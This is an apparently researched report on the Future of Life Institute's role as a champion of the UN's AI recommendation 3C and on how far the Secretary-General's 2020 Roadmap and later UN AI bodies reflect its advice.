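FLI had a formal role at the UN, unlike at the OECD. In late 2019, UN officials chose it as a "champion", one of several governments and organisations that would lead an expert group on recommendation 3C, which concerned AI. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation had made the recommendation, and the expert group was to advise the UN on what to do about it. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded to all the panel's recommendations in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020.

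### The panel and its recommendation on AI

Guterres convened the panel in July 2018 to suggest how governments, companies and others could cooperate on digital technology. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired it. The 20 members served in a personal capacity, and none came from FLI. They met in person three times and submitted their report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019.

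Most of the report was about other subjects, such as internet access, human rights online and cyber security. In recommendation 3C, the panel asked for four things:

- Designers should make it possible to explain the decisions of autonomous systems and to hold humans accountable for their use.
- Audits and certification schemes should check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, which governments and other groups should develop together.
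- Nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.
- Governments, companies and others should work out together how to apply principles such as transparency and non-bias in different social settings.

The demand about life-and-death decisions went well beyond the OECD principles of the previous month.

### How the UN chose the champions

Fabrizio Hochschild, a special adviser to Guterres, ran the follow-up to the report. His team emailed more than 400 organisations to ask how they wanted to take the recommendations forward. More than 80 had replied in writing by the autumn of 2019, according to the team's summary of the feedback, the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Respondents on 3C generally agreed that AI should be ethical and centred on people. Some warned that developers were testing risky systems on vulnerable people and in poorer countries, while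 rich countries dominated the debate about regulation. Others wanted developing countries to get help making their own AI policy. On weapons, respondents wanted some human involvement in any use of force, and safeguards against autonomous systems accidentally escalating a conflict.

The team described the recommendations on cyber security and on the institutions for digital cooperation as politically controversial, but did not say this of 3C. FLI therefore appeared to have joined one of the easier discussions.

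Organisations could also volunteer to lead or join one of eight discussion groups, which the UN called round tables. According to the UN's web page *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, it picked the champions from these volunteers, considering their experience, their engagement with the panel in 2019, and the mix of regions and types of organisation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes in *Global AI governance at the UN* that the UN invited it to be a champion. Both accounts may be right, since the UN could have invited FLI after it volunteered.

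Hochschild's team wanted each group to have a few champions and 10 to 20 "key constituents" from different parts of the world. The champions would host a first online meeting in December 2019, where the group would agree on a realistic outcome for the General Assembly session of September 2020, set milestones, and identify anyone missing from the discussion. The results would inform the Roadmap. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that joined the AI group as a key constituent, described the task as advising on the status and feasibility of the recommendations. Champions therefore had some control over the agenda and who took part, but could not decide what Guterres would write.

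The AI group held its round table on 16 December 2019. It may have met again before the Roadmap came out, but no record of a later session has been found. No minutes or copy of the champions' advice to the UN have been found either, so it is hard to say what FLI itself contributed.

### Conflicting lists and dates

A UN note from December 2019 lists five champions for 3C: Finland, France, FLI, Hochschild's office and UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's initiative on big data and AI. FLI's list also includes UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. At a meeting of senior UN officials in July 2020, the chair called UNESCO a co-champion of 3C, according to the United Nations System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020). UNESCO probably joined in the first half of 2020, though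 the December note may have left it out.

Hochschild's team had announced three champions for each recommendation, but both lists are longer. The team may not have counted every UN office, or may have let the AI group grow.

FLI became a champion in 2019, although a document it published in 2026 gives the year as 2021. Its history page lists the UN role under 2019. Hochschild's team had finalised the champions before the December meetings, and Guterres described their selection in the past tense in a report dated 29 May 2020.

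It is less clear when the role ended. *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) uses the past tense, saying that FLI had taken part in the Roadmap as "the civil society champion for AI". But in recommendations for an international AI summit, four years after the Roadmap came out, the Future of Life Institute (2024) wrote that it "serves as" the champion. The title of champion is fair, since FLI was the only civil society group on either list, but it could suggest that FLI led the work alone, though it shared the role with two governments and several parts of the UN.

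### What the Roadmap did with 3C

Guterres presented the Roadmap on 11 June 2020. The formal version, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), is a report by the Secretary-General to the General Assembly, so governments did not negotiate its wording or vote on it. Guterres assessed each of the panel's recommendations in the first main part and listed what he planned to do in the second.

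He wrote that 3C had attracted "hundreds of responses", but he put the number of organisations that sent feedback on any recommendation at "more than 100". The figures are hard to reconcile unless many organisations sent several comments.

His assessment focused on three gaps in international work on AI. First, developing countries were largely absent from the main forums. Second, over 160 sets of AI principles existed, but no common platform brought them together. Third, governments needed more expertise to oversee AI and use it well. Respondents had raised the first and third gaps before the AI group met, so these cannot have originated with the champions. ICT4Peace had also pointed out the large number of existing principles and wanted the UN to build on them.

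The table compares 3C with the two parts of the Roadmap.

| What the panel asked for in 3C | Guterres's assessment | His planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable decisions | Not discussed | None |
| Humans accountable for AI | Not discussed | None |
| Audits and certification | Not discussed | A possible exchange of views on standards and compliance |
| No life-and-death decisions by machines | Supported, and linked to his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | None, beyond support for AI that "promotes peace" |
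| Non-bias | AI must not worsen inequality or discrimination | Support for AI based on human rights |
| Cooperation among governments, companies and others | Gaps in representation, coordination and expertise | A new advisory body |

Guterres left out much of the detail in 3C. He reproduced the panel's words on explanation and audits in a footnote but did not discuss them. He quoted the panel's demand on weapons and agreed with it. He noted that governments were already discussing the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and did not propose any action of his own.

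Explanation and accountability stayed on the UN's agenda through UNESCO, which was drafting a global recommendation on the ethics of AI. At the July 2020 meeting, officials from across the UN system said the draft could put more emphasis on accountability and transparency. They also supported assessing the impact of AI systems in advance. UNESCO's member states had ordered the work in November 2019, before the 3C group first met, so it was not a result of the group's advice.

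The Roadmap's main new idea was the advisory body, which the panel had not asked for in 3C. Guterres wrote that he intended to establish a body of governments, UN organisations, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would advise him and the wider world on AI that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and promotes peace". It could also be a forum for members to share good practice. He gave no date or budget and did not say how he would choose the members.

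### Whether the UN adopted FLI's recommendations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its recommendations "were adopted" in the Roadmap. On its page about the UN, FLI makes the more specific and modest claim that it and the other champions recommended the advisory body together.

Only the first of the three questions for judging influence has a clear answer. The UN's own list confirms that FLI took part. The Roadmap also contains an advisory body, which FLI says the champions recommended. But without the champions' original advice, outsiders can't check whether they proposed the body, supported someone else's proposal or commented on a draft by Hochschild's staff.

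FLI lists three purposes for the body: building global capacity for AI, addressing the lack of representation in global discussions, and using AI to support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the Roadmap, lists the same three purposes in almost identical words. FLI wrote its page at least two years after the Roadmap, when the UN was already preparing for a summit in 2024, so it most likely copied the list from the summary. The similar wording therefore does little to support FLI's case. With NIST, by contrast, FLI's letter came first.

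The UN's account of how the round tables influenced the Roadmap is polite but vague. Guterres wrote that the groups "provided invaluable advice, which was carefully considered". He was describing all eight groups and did not credit any proposal to a particular participant. His statement also does not establish that the UN accepted the advice.

Hochschild's office coordinated the whole follow-up and also championed 3C. The recommendation for an advisory body therefore came partly from Guterres's own staff, and it is hard to know how much persuading he needed. Other groups had similar ideas. ICT4Peace had earlier asked the High-level Panel for a UN body on technology and AI that would set principles for responsible research and coordinate their implementation, a larger job than giving advice.

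The only idea that a UN official publicly credited to FLI does not appear in the Roadmap. In a December 2020 speech, *Opening Remarks by Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild*, Hochschild (2020) supported a kind of Hippocratic oath in which AI researchers would promise to put humans first and do no harm. He attributed the recommendation to Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and said the High-level Panel had also made it. The speech shows that the official who ran the process listened to Tegmark. It does not show where the idea for the advisory body came from, and Hochschild mentioned that proposal without naming FLI.

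The Roadmap also does not discuss the concerns that set FLI apart from other groups, such as AI systems with the wrong goals, highly general AI and risks to human survival. Guterres named deepfakes, autonomous weapons and facial recognition as dangers, which many organisations were raising at the time. FLI could fairly say that it helped lead a group that advised the UN, and that Guterres took up an idea the group supported, but "adopted" suggests more than the UN has confirmed.

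### Peace and autonomous weapons

FLI remained a champion after the Roadmap was published. In September 2020 it hosted a consultation, "Artificial Intelligence and the Promotion of Peace", with participants from several kinds of organisation. The only account found is FLI's one-paragraph *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022*, on the UN disarmament office's website. FLI reported three conclusions about how to connect work on AI with work on disarmament: include more people, involve private companies better, and move beyond guiding principles.

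The last of these, the most pointed, probably refers to the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that governments endorsed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and some mines. Its members had been discussing autonomous weapons for years and had agreed on little besides the principles. FLI does not say who attended the consultation or whether anyone disagreed, so the conclusions may be close to what FLI already thought.

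FLI then took its case to the treaty talks, to which Guterres had left the question of life-and-death decisions. It took part in the 2021 sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts, the forum in which the treaty's members discuss autonomous weapons, and in the treaty's Sixth Review Conference that December. It also spoke at an intergovernmental conference on "Safeguarding Human Control", at the invitation of Austria's foreign minister. Outside groups can speak at the treaty meetings, but only governments decide, and they do so by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The Review Conference agreed to continue the talks but did not agree to negotiate a ban. In its summary, FLI records its attendance but does not claim to have changed any government's position.

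### From the promised body to the Global Dialogue

Hochschild was still describing the advisory body as a proposal in December 2020, and Guterres did not form it until October 2023, more than three years after the 2020 Roadmap. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), traces the body's origin to the Roadmap. Its members also found that the gap in representation had not closed. Seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives they compared, while 118 took part in none.

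Amandeep Singh Gill also provided continuity in personnel. He had helped run the High-level Panel's secretariat in 2018 and 2019, and by 2023 he was the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, a post Guterres had promised in the Roadmap.

FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member of the new body. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists him as a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk rather than of FLI. Nothing found so far connects his appointment to FLI's work as a champion.

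Meanwhile, governments were preparing the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology for the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. FLI made two submissions in 2023. The first, a letter to Gill in March, covered four issues: finding and reducing risks, technological partnership, shared benefits, and the principle of loyalty that FLI had proposed to NIST.

For the second submission, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consulted 41 people from 25 organisations, who answered a survey, then voted and commented on the resulting proposals. FLI grouped the principles they favoured under five headings: reducing risks throughout an AI system's life, transparency and explainability, accountability, fairness, and shared prosperity. Loyalty was not among them. Two of the five had been in 3C and had received little attention in the Roadmap. The consultation is better evidence of wider support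 than a letter from FLI alone, although FLI organised it and presumably chose whom to invite.

The UN adopted the Compact at the summit in September 2024 (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, 2025). In it, governments agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The advisory body had recommended a panel and a dialogue in its final report only days earlier, and the General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. In 2020, Guterres had planned for a single body to perform similar functions by providing guidance and serving as a forum.

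Yoshua Bengio, who signed FLI's open letter to the European Commission in 2020, now co-chairs the scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the two have briefed member states at the United Nations. The Dialogue is meant to be annual. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) was still suggesting how to organise it. The Dialogue met in July, and its second day included a session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

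Each step from the Roadmap to the advisory body, and then to the panel and the Dialogue, is documented. FLI's role is documented only at the start, as one of the champions of 3C, and in 2023, as one of many groups that submitted views on the Compact. No UN document found so far credits FLI with the advisory body, the panel or the Dialogue.
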